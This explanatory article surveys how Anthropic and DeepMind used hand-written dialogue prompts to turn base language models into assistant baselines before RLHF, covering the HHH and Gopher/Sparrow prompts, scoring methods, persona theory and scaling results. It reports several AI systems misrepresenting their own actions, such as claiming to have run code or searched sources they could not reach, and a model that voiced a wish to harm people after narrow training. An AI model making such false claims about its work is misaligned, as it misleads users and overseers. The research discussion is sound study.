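# Prompted base models as assistant baselines in early alignment research (2021–2022)

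## Why did a language model need a prompt to behave as an assistant?

A prompted assistant is a language model that holds a conversation because someone has put a hand-written text, usually a sample dialogue, before the user's message. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI laboratories Anthropic and DeepMind built several prompted assistants to see how well such a simple method would work. They also wanted a baseline for judging assistants made with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between replies and takes more resources.

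### What a base model does

Underneath a prompted assistant is a base model, a language model whose only training was to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, write the probability of a whole text X as the product of these predictions:

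P(X) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Gopher was trained this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

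This procedure does not treat answering a question differently from any other way of continuing a text. Rae and colleagues gave Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?" and sampled three continuations. The first was a first-person story about lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night after a dream. The second resembled a blog post in which the Golden Globes were over and the writer needed a list of films to see. The third continued with more questions, beginning with "Where am I headed?". None of them replies to the question, but each is a reasonable guess at what might follow it on a web page, and the training rewarded only such guesses. Rae and colleagues explain that language models learn to reproduce their input distribution, and that conversation is a different task.

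OpenAI had the same trouble with GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, gave the press the example of asking the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, such as explaining climate change to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike compared the model's output to a guess at the pattern of "text on a random webpage". A list of similar requests is a likely pattern because web pages include worksheets and lists of essay topics. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different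 goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The base models may have had the knowledge to answer despite these failures. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that later training on human feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. If that is right, the practical problem is how to elicit those abilities, and the easiest way to try is to put a well-chosen text before the question.

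### In-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already tested in-context learning. The researchers put a description of a task, some worked examples, or both into the model's input and let it continue the text, without updating its weights. A zero-shot test gives only an instruction, a one-shot test adds one example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, which GPT-3 had to answer without consulting documents, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gap between the three settings often widened as models grew, which gave later researchers a reason to expect more from prompts on larger models.

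Let C be the prompt and X the text that follows it. Without a prompt, the model samples from P(X), the distribution it learned in training. With the prompt, it uses the same weights to sample from P(X|C), the distribution of X given C.

Training the model further on the text of the prompt would have a different effect from prompting it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. When the list is in the prompt, the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. If the model is instead trained on the list, it does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text. It only becomes more likely to produce lists of that sort, because training changes P(X), the model's overall probability distribution over text.

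To produce an assistant, the prompt C is a text in which a polite and accurate assistant talks with a person. After such a text, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer in the same manner. Rae and colleagues called their own prompted Gopher "still just a language model". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likewise describes a prompted base model as a "rudimentary" assistant that still predicts text, with the prompt making helpful responses the most probable.

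Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the examples in its input or recognises one from its training. For the assistant's character, later evidence favours recognition. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of two models trained as assistants, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the default assistant persona. It then steered the matching base models along that direction as they completed self-descriptions. The completions tended to describe helpful types of people, which suggests that base models contain such characters before they are trained as assistants.

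This evidence may not fully apply to the models of 2021, because base models have changed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can exclude the outputs of other language models from the training text of recent base models, such as Llama. Some developers now add such material on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a late stage of base-model training that includes instructions and worked reasoning. Given the same total amount of text, training with this material produced an average of 50.7 on the developers' benchmarks for base models, compared with 48.8 without it. In one trial, the developers also left in the special markers that open and close a chat turn. The base model then printed the markers in its answers, which caused the automatic grading to fail, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49.43 to 0.

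The older models had few assistant transcripts to learn from. Gopher's training collection dates from November 2020, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the Pile, a public text collection of the same period, as assembled before such transcripts existed in meaningful quantities. Whatever the early prompts achieved therefore relied mostly on human writing. It is less clear how much the newer data matters. The same paper tracked a small OLMo 2 base model through four trillion tokens of text that did include assistant transcripts, and the model's use of the words chatbots use to deny things about themselves stayed flat throughout.

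### Helpful, honest and harmless

A baseline needs a standard to measure it by. Askell and colleagues proposed to call an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", or HHH for short, and they spelled the three words out:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for details it lacks. Ideally it redirects an ill-informed request, such as one for help in building a website in assembly language.
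- An honest assistant gives accurate information and suitable expressions of doubt, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also accurate about its own abilities. Imitating the answers of a humble expert does not count.
- A harmless assistant does not insult or discriminate, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

The authors admitted that the criteria are partly subjective and can conflict, most plainly when one person asks for help in harming another. They thought of alignment more broadly, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order, but chose the three words because they were memorable and covered most of what people want from an assistant. They considered a fourth, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended. DeepMind's researchers borrowed the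 scheme for their assistant Sparrow but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

Askell and colleagues wanted a system that met all three criteria, but they began with a prompt because human feedback is complex and can be costly. They argued that researchers should keep feedback for goals they cannot reach more easily by other means, and that they can identify those goals only after trying the easier means. Prompting took much less work. Two of them wrote Anthropic's prompt informally, before any of the tests existed. For its first feedback-trained assistants, the company then collected about 160,000 human comparisons, according to the counts in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai,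 Jones and colleagues, 2022).

A second reason is that a prompt allows a fairer comparison with trained assistants. When a trained assistant is compared with an unprompted base model, part of the difference comes from the base model's failure to stay in a conversation. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the marker that ends a turn. The weakest version they tested had a prompt with one example conversation. A prompted baseline removes the format problem, so the remaining gap is a better estimate of what the feedback contributed.

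Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompt can only make a model imitate some mix of its training text, which is a problem especially for honesty. For example, a model that imitates a helpful human may imply that it can book a flight, because a helpful human could.

### How RLHF works

The method that the prompted assistants served to judge has four steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already applied them to summaries of Reddit posts, and the assistants of 2022 followed the same outline:

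1. Sample replies. The current assistant writes two or more replies to the same conversation.
2. Collect choices. A person looks at the replies and picks the better one.
3. Train a preference model. This second model takes a conversation with a reply and outputs a single score. Training adjusts it until the scores predict the choices: if one reply scores d points above another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).
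4. Train the assistant against the preference model. The assistant writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable.

Developers can then repeat the steps with the improved assistant, as Anthropic did roughly every week at one stage. OpenAI's version began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate demonstrations that people had written. DeepMind's version added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because reinforcement learning can otherwise lead a model to settle on a single reply that happens to score well.

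The first step requires an assistant whose replies are worth comparing, so researchers used the prompted models as starting points for later systems as well as baselines. Glaese and colleagues began collecting data with a prompted Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter base model. Bai and colleagues began with a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if the prompt were present, the only one they had at the start of the project.

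### The Elo score

Anthropic reported many of its comparisons as Elo scores, a rating system from chess. People talk to two models at once and choose between their replies, and the researchers fit one number to each model so that the differences match the win rates. If a model wins a fraction p of its comparisons with another, its lead is

difference = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1−p))

A model that wins 64% of the time has odds of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of 100 Elo points. A lead of zero means each model wins half the time. Differences in the preference model's scores measure the same lead in different units, with one point equal to about 174 Elo points.

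Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, and they depend on the raters and the test conditions. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between Anthropic's models of different sizes in 2022 than similar tests had found in 2021. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled replies, and thought that a different group of workers, by then used to better models, might also have contributed. Elo gaps from different papers therefore cannot simply be added together.

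### The three model families

Three families of base models carried most of this work.

| Family | Laboratory | Parameters | Training text | Prompted assistant published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Anthropic | seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion | 400 billion tokens | December 2021 |
| Gopher family | DeepMind | six sizes, 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | December 2021 |
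| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | about four times Gopher's | September 2022, as the baseline for Sparrow |

The range of sizes in the first two families let researchers check whether a prompt helps a large model more than a small one. The families also differed in their context window, the most text a model can take in at once, which must hold both the prompt and the conversation. Anthropic's models had a window of 8,192 tokens, while DeepMind trained the Gopher family with one of 2,048.

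The prompted Chinchilla used as a baseline for Sparrow was smaller than the prompted Gopher of the year before, but more capable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) argued that the large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size, and that developers should double the training text whenever they double the parameters. To test this, DeepMind built Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

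## What did the assistant prompts say, and how did they produce a conversation?

Anthropic and DeepMind both prompted these base models with a few sentences describing an AI assistant, followed by sample dialogue. Anthropic's prompt is long and mostly shows the assistant working through people's problems, while DeepMind's is short and much of it covers what the assistant is and what it will not discuss.

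### Anthropic's HHH prompt

Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote the HHH prompt, according to the contributions list in the paper by Askell and colleagues. The prompt has about 4,600 words, and its full text is in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a file that the account jareddk posted on GitHub. The opening paragraph describes an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The AI adds a caveat when it is unsure, but doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. The word "harmless", the third H in the prompt's name, does not appear in the description.

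Fourteen invented conversations follow, with a row of dashes after each. People ask about salting pasta water, the abstract of a famous string theory paper, a poem by Emily Brontë and a vague message from an employer. They also ask the assistant to draft an essay, paraphrase a paragraph and write some Python code. The two longest conversations are about a friend's permissive parenting and a medical symptom.

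The assistant often asks a question before it answers. When someone wants to turn "a dictionary with lots of dictionaries inside it" into a single one, it checks that they mean Python and then asks which character should join the keys. It also expresses doubt. When someone asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia. When the person insists, it recalls that the Awami League won 146 of 300 seats, but phrases this as a question and asks the person to check. After reciting a Yeats poem, it adds that it may have misremembered it.

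The writing is informal and contains errors. In one conversation, a parent credits Thomas Jefferson with writing most of the US Constitution, and the assistant does not correct this, although Jefferson was in Paris when the convention drafted it. In another, the assistant guesses that the name Python is arbitrary, but the language's creator took it from Monty Python. The loop it shows a beginner would not run because the first word is capitalized. A base model that continues this text is conditioned on these mistakes as well as on the assistant's good manners.

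None of the fourteen people asks for help with anything dangerous, so the assistant never refuses such a request. It comes closest to refusing when someone asks whether women should stay home and be housewives. The assistant offers to describe how different cultures have seen the question, but says it isn't prepared to give a "right answer" on moral matters that cultures still dispute. After the person presses twice more, it cites the United Nations' position that women have a right to work outside the home. Askell and colleagues nevertheless observed that their prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and they credited the "personality" that the prompt gave the assistant.

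### DeepMind's prompts for Gopher and Chinchilla

The prompt for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher (DPG) introduces "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant" named Gopher. It describes Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive, and says it "always tells the truth". DeepMind's researchers wrote both sides of the single conversation that follows, which has thirteen exchanges. Most replies are one or two sentences long. The user tests Gopher with a string of nonsense letters, and Gopher asks them to rephrase it. Gopher also gives the date of the French Revolution when asked, and rejects the stereotype when invited to complete a sexist analogy about doctors.

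DeepMind's and Anthropic's prompts both include a user with a tingling limb. DeepMind's user mentions a tingling right leg, and Gopher replies that it isn't a doctor and that it's always best to ask one. Anthropic's user has a tingling left hand and has been advised to go to the emergency room. The assistant also says that it has no medical training, but it then asks how long the tingling has lasted, lists the warning signs of an emergency, asks whether the symptom began suddenly, and suggests an urgent care appointment. Both replies show caution, but Anthropic's also shows how to be useful, at the risk of giving bad medical advice.

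Context window size partly explains the difference. DeepMind's prompt used roughly 800 of the 2,048 tokens in Gopher's context window, which left about 1,250 for the conversation. Anthropic's prompt would not have fitted in that window, and it filled more than half of the larger window of Anthropic's models.

Glaese and colleagues revised the Gopher prompt for their baseline, Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla (DPC). They renamed the assistant Sparrow, which is also the name of their trained system, and added three questions, about the assistant's father, its emotions and today's date. The assistant answers that it has no family or body, that it is a computer program without feelings, and that it does not know what day it is.

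A second prompt was written for a version of DPC that could use Google. This prompt gives the current date and describes Sparrow as giving only information that the search results support. In seven of its nine exchanges, a search query and a result come before the reply. One user asks what year Big Ben was transported from Paris, and Sparrow uses an encyclopedia page to explain that the bell was never in Paris.

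The researchers used two more prompts to gather data. The first made the assistant easier to provoke for adversarial probing, in which people deliberately try to make it break a rule. The researchers cut the sentences about politeness and truth, along with every exchange in which Sparrow declines something. They left in the user's reply "I'm going to refrain from that for now", although the question it answers is gone. The second prompt made the model play the user. It has no sample dialogue, only a description of the conversation and a note on "how deeply curious the User is".

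| Prompt | Sample dialogue | Role description | What the assistant declines | Claims about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH prompt | 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all | Helpful, polite, honest, humble but knowledgeable | A verdict on a moral question | Hazy memory, no medical training |
| DPG | 13 exchanges, about 800 tokens in all | Knowledgeable, respectful, inclusive, always truthful | A political opinion, medical advice | A language model in a data center, "a genius" |
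| DPC without search | 15 exchanges | Same as DPG | Same as DPG | Same as DPG, plus no body, family or emotions |
| DPC with search | 9 exchanges, 7 with a search | Same as DPG, plus use of Google and the date | A personal opinion on the Nobel Prize | A program that can search but not otherwise act |
| Less safe DPC | 7 exchanges | Knowledgeable, does its best to answer | Nothing | A language model in a Google data center |
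| User role | None | Same as DPG, plus the date and a curious user | Nothing | None |

Glaese and colleagues pointed out that their prompt for DeepMind's Sparrow, unlike Anthropic's prompt, has examples of the assistant declining to answer in order to avoid harm. Sparrow declines to compare two presidents and to give medical advice. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because neither prompt includes a request for help in hurting someone, such as a request for a bomb recipe, that the assistant refuses.

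### Assembling one reply

A prompt only becomes a conversation with the help of an ordinary computer program, which puts the text together and decides where each reply ends. For DPG it worked like this:

1. The program starts with the prompt and adds every earlier message in the conversation, each behind a label with the speaker's name and a colon.
2. It adds the person's new message behind the label "User".
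3. It adds a blank line and the label "Gopher", so that the text breaks off exactly where the assistant's reply should begin.
4. The base model continues the text one token at a time.
5. When the model writes the user's label, or reaches a maximum length, the program stops it, removes the label and shows the rest as Gopher's reply.

The model has no memory between turns, so the program sends the whole text again each time. Anthropic's program worked in much the same way and stopped the model when it wrote "Human:". Without a stopping point, a base model can continue past the end of its reply. When Askell and colleagues let their models run on in one test, the models also wrote the person's answer, typically a line such as "Thanks! This looks great!" The prompts contain dozens of examples of the format, enough for even the untrained DPC to follow it most of the time. DPC's program treated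 any label at the end of the model's reply as the end of the turn.

In step 4, DeepMind used nucleus sampling, which stops the model from choosing very unlikely tokens. Let p be a number between 0 and 1. The program ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group V, starting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least p. It discards the others and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

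P′(x) = P(x) / Σ P(v), with the sum over all tokens v in V

DeepMind set p to 0.8. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04. The first two total only 0.75, so the program also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.90. It divides each of the three probabilities by 0.90, giving about 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, and draws the next token from these three. The last two tokens can't appear. Without this cutoff, a small chance of an absurd word at each step would add up to a large one over a hundred-token reply. The same question can still get different replies.

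The labels also determine whose turn the model writes. If the program ends the text with the user's label, the same model writes the user's next question. Glaese and colleagues used this method to generate both sides of the dialogues that their raters judged.

### How DPC chose whether to search

Some of DeepMind's baselines always searched before replying and others never did. A third version made the choice for each message, and it did so without any extra training. The program took the conversation so far and asked how probable the model found each of two labels as the next piece of text: "Search Query" or "Sparrow". A label can consist of several tokens t₁, …, tₖ, so the program added up the logarithms of their probabilities:

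log P(label | context) = Σ log P(tᵢ | context, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The label with the higher total was selected. The context for this decision included another prompt, similar to the search prompt, in which factual questions lead to a search query, while small talk and questions about the assistant lead to a reply without a search. In effect, the model predicted whether the transcript of such a conversation would contain a search at that point.

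If "Sparrow" won, the program switched to the prompt without search and the model wrote a reply. If "Search Query" won, the program switched to the search prompt and the model wrote a query. The program sent the query to Google, took the title and a fragment of text from a page it found, and inserted them into the conversation. It then added Sparrow's label, and the model wrote a reply. One message could therefore require two prompts and two or three runs of the model.

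This design gave DPC access to facts more recent than its training data, but nothing ensured that its replies used them. The line about giving only supported information was part of the text that the model continued, and the program did not check the reply against the fragment.

### Claims the model could not back up

Other statements in the prompts have the same weakness. The sentence that Gopher "always tells the truth" makes truthful-sounding replies more probable, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In one conversation published with the Gopher paper, a researcher asked about the history of Prague Castle. DPG replied that it wasn't sure it had learned this and offered to look it up. When the researcher accepted, DPG gave a founding date and the names of two kings as if it had looked them up, although it had no way to do so.

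DeepMind's prompts contained several claims about the model that were false when written. In both the Gopher and Sparrow prompts, the assistant says it "was trained not to have opinions" on politics, but base models receive no such training. In the Sparrow prompt, the assistant also calls itself "much bigger than anything that came before me", but that prompt was used with Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

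Anthropic's description is more careful, since its assistant only "tries" to avoid false information. The instructions for its testers, which jareddk published in the same place, warn more bluntly that the AI may make up information and website addresses. Even so, when Askell and colleagues tested the assistant's programming, they began its answer with the words "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct" to fit the coding problems into the dialogue format. This claim was false, because the model had not yet written the function.

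Such claims can still improve the model's answers if they would make a good answer more likely in an ordinary document. For example, correct code is more likely to follow a programmer's statement that the code works than to follow an admission that it may not. Partly because these claims need not be true of the model, some writers came to think of the assistant as a fictional character.

### The assistant as a character

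Askell and colleagues had written in 2021 that models take on the "style and persona implicit in the prompt". In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus turned this idea into a general theory in the essay "Simulators". *janus simulators*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the theory by contrasting GPT with three kinds of AI that earlier theorists had debated: agents, which pursue goals by themselves; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT is none of these and instead resembles the laws of physics, which govern the movements of rocks and of people with opposite goals but have no goals themselves. A language model can likewise produce an honest speaker or a liar, depending on the text it continues.

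*preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to janus's writings, applies the idea to "purely self-supervised" models such as GPT-3, which are base models, so the prompted assistants of 2021 are the simplest case for the theory. In one of DeepMind's published conversations, the assistant character played another character. When the user asked DPG to pretend to be Ada Lovelace, it gave her year of birth and named her parents in the first person. When the user told it to stop pretending, it went back to describing itself as a giant language model and a "sophisticated AI assistant". The weights were the same throughout, and each time the model continued the text with what the current speaker would plausibly say.

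Marks and colleagues make the best-supported case for this view. They note that predicting a story well requires keeping track of its characters. In one story they use, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A base model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which required it to represent what David wanted and what Linda did not know. The assistant in a dialogue prompt is another character, and the model can use the same abilities to work out how the assistant would reply. Marks and colleagues argue that later training refines this character rather than replacing it.

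Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of the character was enough to change the model's behaviour, as the opening lines of a prompt are meant to do. Similarly, in another experiment, training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people, but the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but it implied different things about the person writing it.

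The theory also explains why trained assistants make claims that could only be true of a human. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model in charge of a vending machine told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Their developers had no reason to teach them to say such things, but the mistakes make sense if the assistant is a character assembled largely from human ones.

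nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, applied the idea to the history of the HHH assistant and drew a less comfortable conclusion. One reader, commenting on *the void*, summarised its main insight: developers built the assistant from a "highly underspecified starting point", and what people wrote about language models later filled in part of the rest. Anthropic's prompt supports the first half of this. It calls the assistant an AI in the opening paragraph, but in the fourteen conversations the assistant never mentions being one, and it never explains how it works or who made it. The model has to guess all of that. DeepMind's prompts do answer such questions, partly with false statements, so the gap was not an unavoidable feature of prompting.

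The second half is more contested, because it implies that public discussion of dangerous AI could help make assistants dangerous. evhub, a commenter on the essay, agreed with most of it but rejected this point, arguing that such discussion might make a bad character slightly more likely in the base model, but that later training has a much stronger effect and decides the outcome. An experiment cited by Marks and colleagues weakens this reply. Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a base model's training text, and the assistant they later trained from it behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, and the later training did not erase the difference. evhub's objection also can't apply to the prompted assistants of 2021, because they had no later training to change what the base model had learned before the prompt selected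 a character.

Others have replied by questioning how much the word "character" explains. Kind (2025) argues in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also play characters, for example when they change how they speak to suit their company, so playing a part doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person. In April 2026, nostalgebraist reported in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that the personas of newer assistants seem less coherent even as the models become more capable. This report is based on impressions rather than measurements. If the impression is right, a single stable character describes recent assistants less well than older ones.

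A more serious problem is that the theory can explain almost any result. After answering several questions about black holes correctly, DPG answered that 15 times 7 is 5. A defender can say that the model was writing an expert character but couldn't do the multiplication itself. If it had answered correctly, the defender could have credited the character's expertise. Marks and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have included the number for a purpose unrelated to the character, such as a coded message. Only the last possibility would count against their theory, and a reader can't easily tell which one is true.

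For a prompted model, though, researchers can separate the first two possibilities by changing the prompt and repeating the question. If the model multiplies correctly when the question follows a page of worked arithmetic, then it has the ability, and the assistant character caused the earlier mistake. If it fails with every prompt they try, it probably can't do the multiplication, and a better description of the assistant won't help.

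## Did prompting help large models more than small ones, and what did it cost?

On most of Anthropic's tests, the HHH prompt helped large models more than small ones and hurt them less. Small models sometimes did worse with the prompt than without it. Askell and colleagues used base models that differed mainly in size, so size probably explains most of the variation. Some tests are weaker evidence than others. One category had only about fifty questions, the human comparisons included no unprompted model, and the researchers later corrected their scoring of one benchmark.

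### The HHH comparisons

The researchers wrote about fifty test items each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category called "other". Each item has a query and two replies, one better than the other. A program scores each reply using the model's probabilities, without having the model write anything, and the model is right if the better reply scores higher.

The obvious score is the probability of the reply given the query, but this favours short replies, because each additional token lowers the total. The researchers instead used a score called mutual information:

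I(a, q) = log[P(a|q) / P(a)]

Here q is the query, a is the reply, and P(a) is the probability of the reply when the query is absent. The score measures how much the query raises the probability of the reply.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take two painkillers together. One reply is "Yes." and the other is "That depends on which two. A pharmacist can check." Let the short reply have two tokens, a probability of 0.1 after the query and 0.05 without it. Let the long one have twelve tokens, a probability of 10⁻¹² after the query and 10⁻¹⁸ without it. With base-10 logarithms, three ways of scoring give these results:

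| Score | "Yes." | "That depends…" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P(a\|q) | −1 | −12 | "Yes." |
| log P(a\|q) divided by number of tokens | −0.5 | −1 | "Yes." |
| log[P(a\|q) / P(a)] | 0.3 | 6 | "That depends…" |

"Yes" can follow thousands of questions, so this question only doubles its probability. The long reply is very rare in general, but the question makes it a million times more probable. Averaging over tokens, the more common correction for length, would still have chosen "Yes" here. Brown and colleagues had used mutual information for several of their GPT-3 tests, and Askell and colleagues found that it made a significant difference to their results. But mutual information also gives a low score to replies such as "I'm not sure", which fit thousands of questions, even when they are the honest answer.

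With the prompt, larger models tended to choose the better reply more often. Size also helped somewhat without the prompt, because the researchers had made no effort to separate good behaviour from general ability. For example, a larger model is more likely to identify the accurate answer of two, and this raises its honesty score even if it is no more honest. The gap between the prompted and unprompted results, which measures the prompt's effect, widened with model size.

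The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made up information in conversation. Part of the explanation is that the honesty items overlap most with ability. They test accuracy, expressions of humility, and whether the model recognises that another source would be more useful. Whether a reply is honest also depends on what the speaker knows, which the items did not take into account. The researchers called this a major weakness. The format also matters, because a model can prefer the better of two replies written by someone else and still write a false one itself.

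Larger prompted models did better on harmlessness, even though the prompt shows no refusals of dangerous requests. The researchers called this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising". Larger models are better at in-context learning, so they should be better at recognising from fourteen friendly conversations what sort of assistant is speaking and how it would treat a request that the conversations don't include.

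Each category has only 50 items, so a model that gets 75% of them right has a standard error of about six percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring model sizes in a single category therefore mean little, but the trend over all 200 items is more reliable. In later work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues ran the same comparisons on preference models trained on human choices. These greatly outperformed both plain language models and models trained to imitate the effect of the prompt.

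### TruthfulQA and its correction

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Its creators designed it so that larger models would do worse, since a model that learns more from human writing also learns more human misconceptions. Anthropic's larger unprompted models were less accurate than its smaller ones. Among models that Anthropic had trained to behave as if the HHH prompt were present, the larger ones were more accurate.

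In the first versions of the paper, this reversal happened mostly because the prompt made small models worse, and the researchers described it as a "pyrrhic victory". A trend that rises with model size would be good news for alignment only if it rose because the prompt made large models better.

Those versions also departed from the benchmark's standard format and scoring. The official method for MC1, the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and checks whether the true answer has the highest total. The second version's main results instead used the mutual-information score from the HHH comparisons. In an appendix comparing three scores, the trends with model size were similar, but accuracy differed greatly. This was a serious problem for comparing the figures with published results for other models.

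The third version corrected the formatting and the metric, which made the implications for alignment slightly better. With the prompt, larger models were still more accurate than smaller ones on a test built to produce the opposite result. The earlier accuracy figures no longer held, nor did the claim that depended on them most, that the prompt's success was almost entirely the failure of small models. Bai and colleagues later used MC1 to test their RLHF models and found that the training improved the accuracy of large models, and that the improvement grew with model size.

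In another experiment, the researchers used examples from TruthfulQA itself as the prompt. Accuracy rose dramatically, by much more than with the HHH prompt, which Olsson and Kaplan had written before the benchmark was available. The researchers concluded that the problem TruthfulQA exposes is not a difficult alignment challenge on its own. That is reasonable if the models had already learned the true answers and the prompt only had to signal that truth was wanted. But the examples also show that the test consists of trick questions. A model can learn from them to avoid the popular answer, and may still repeat misconceptions in ordinary conversation.

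### What people preferred

In the human comparisons, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies during a conversation with the models. The interface randomly assigned the replies to positions A and B. It also displayed both at the speed of the slower model, so that workers could not easily identify a large model by its delay. The researchers collected about 6,000 choices, usually three to five per conversation.

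All five sizes in the main comparison had the full HHH prompt. The formula given earlier converts their win rates into Elo points. For the 13-billion-parameter model (13B) against the 3-billion one, it gives

400 × log₁₀(0.66/0.34) ≈ 115

| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model preferred | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800M | 200M | 66% | 115 |
| 3B | 800M | 60% | 70 |
| 13B | 3B | 66% | 115 |
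| 52B | 13B | 55% | 35 |

Up to 13B parameters, the Elo score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Workers preferred the 13B model to the 200M one 87% of the time. That is a lead of about 330 Elo points for a model 66 times as large, or about 180 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the 52B model would have led the 13B model by about 110 points and won 65% of their comparisons, but it won 55%. The 52B and 13B models each won 66% of their comparisons with the 3B model.

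The researchers blamed the plateau on the workers and did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. The workers were US-based contractors with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had only simple instructions and could earn more by finishing quickly. A hurried reader can tell a coherent reply from an incoherent one, but may not notice that a fluent explanation is wrong. This account is plausible, but the comparisons can't confirm it. The workers may also have asked questions that a 13B model could already answer well, in which case even a careful judge would have seen little difference between the replies.

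The researchers also compared the full prompt with a shorter one with only one example conversation. The shorter prompt won 44% of its comparisons at 13B and 47% at 52B, so the other thirteen conversations added about 42 Elo points at 13B and 21 at 52B. The longer prompt appeared to help the larger model less, but the difference is too small to rely on. If the researchers had spread the 6,000 choices evenly over the fourteen pairs of models they tested, each pair would have had about 430, and each win rate would have had a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because choices within a conversation are related, since a weak early reply affects what the worker asks next.

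Later experiments also found that the first few examples give most of the benefit. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) prompted the 70-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 with example questions and answers, and had OpenAI's models grade its replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 4.62 with one example and 4.74 with three. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) found that performance stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, even with high-quality examples.

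The human comparisons excluded unprompted models because those models had trouble with the dialogue format. The results therefore do not show whether prompting helped large models more than small ones. The Elo scores show that people preferred larger prompted models to smaller ones, but not how much of that preference came from the prompt, since larger models also know more and write better.

### What the prompt cost

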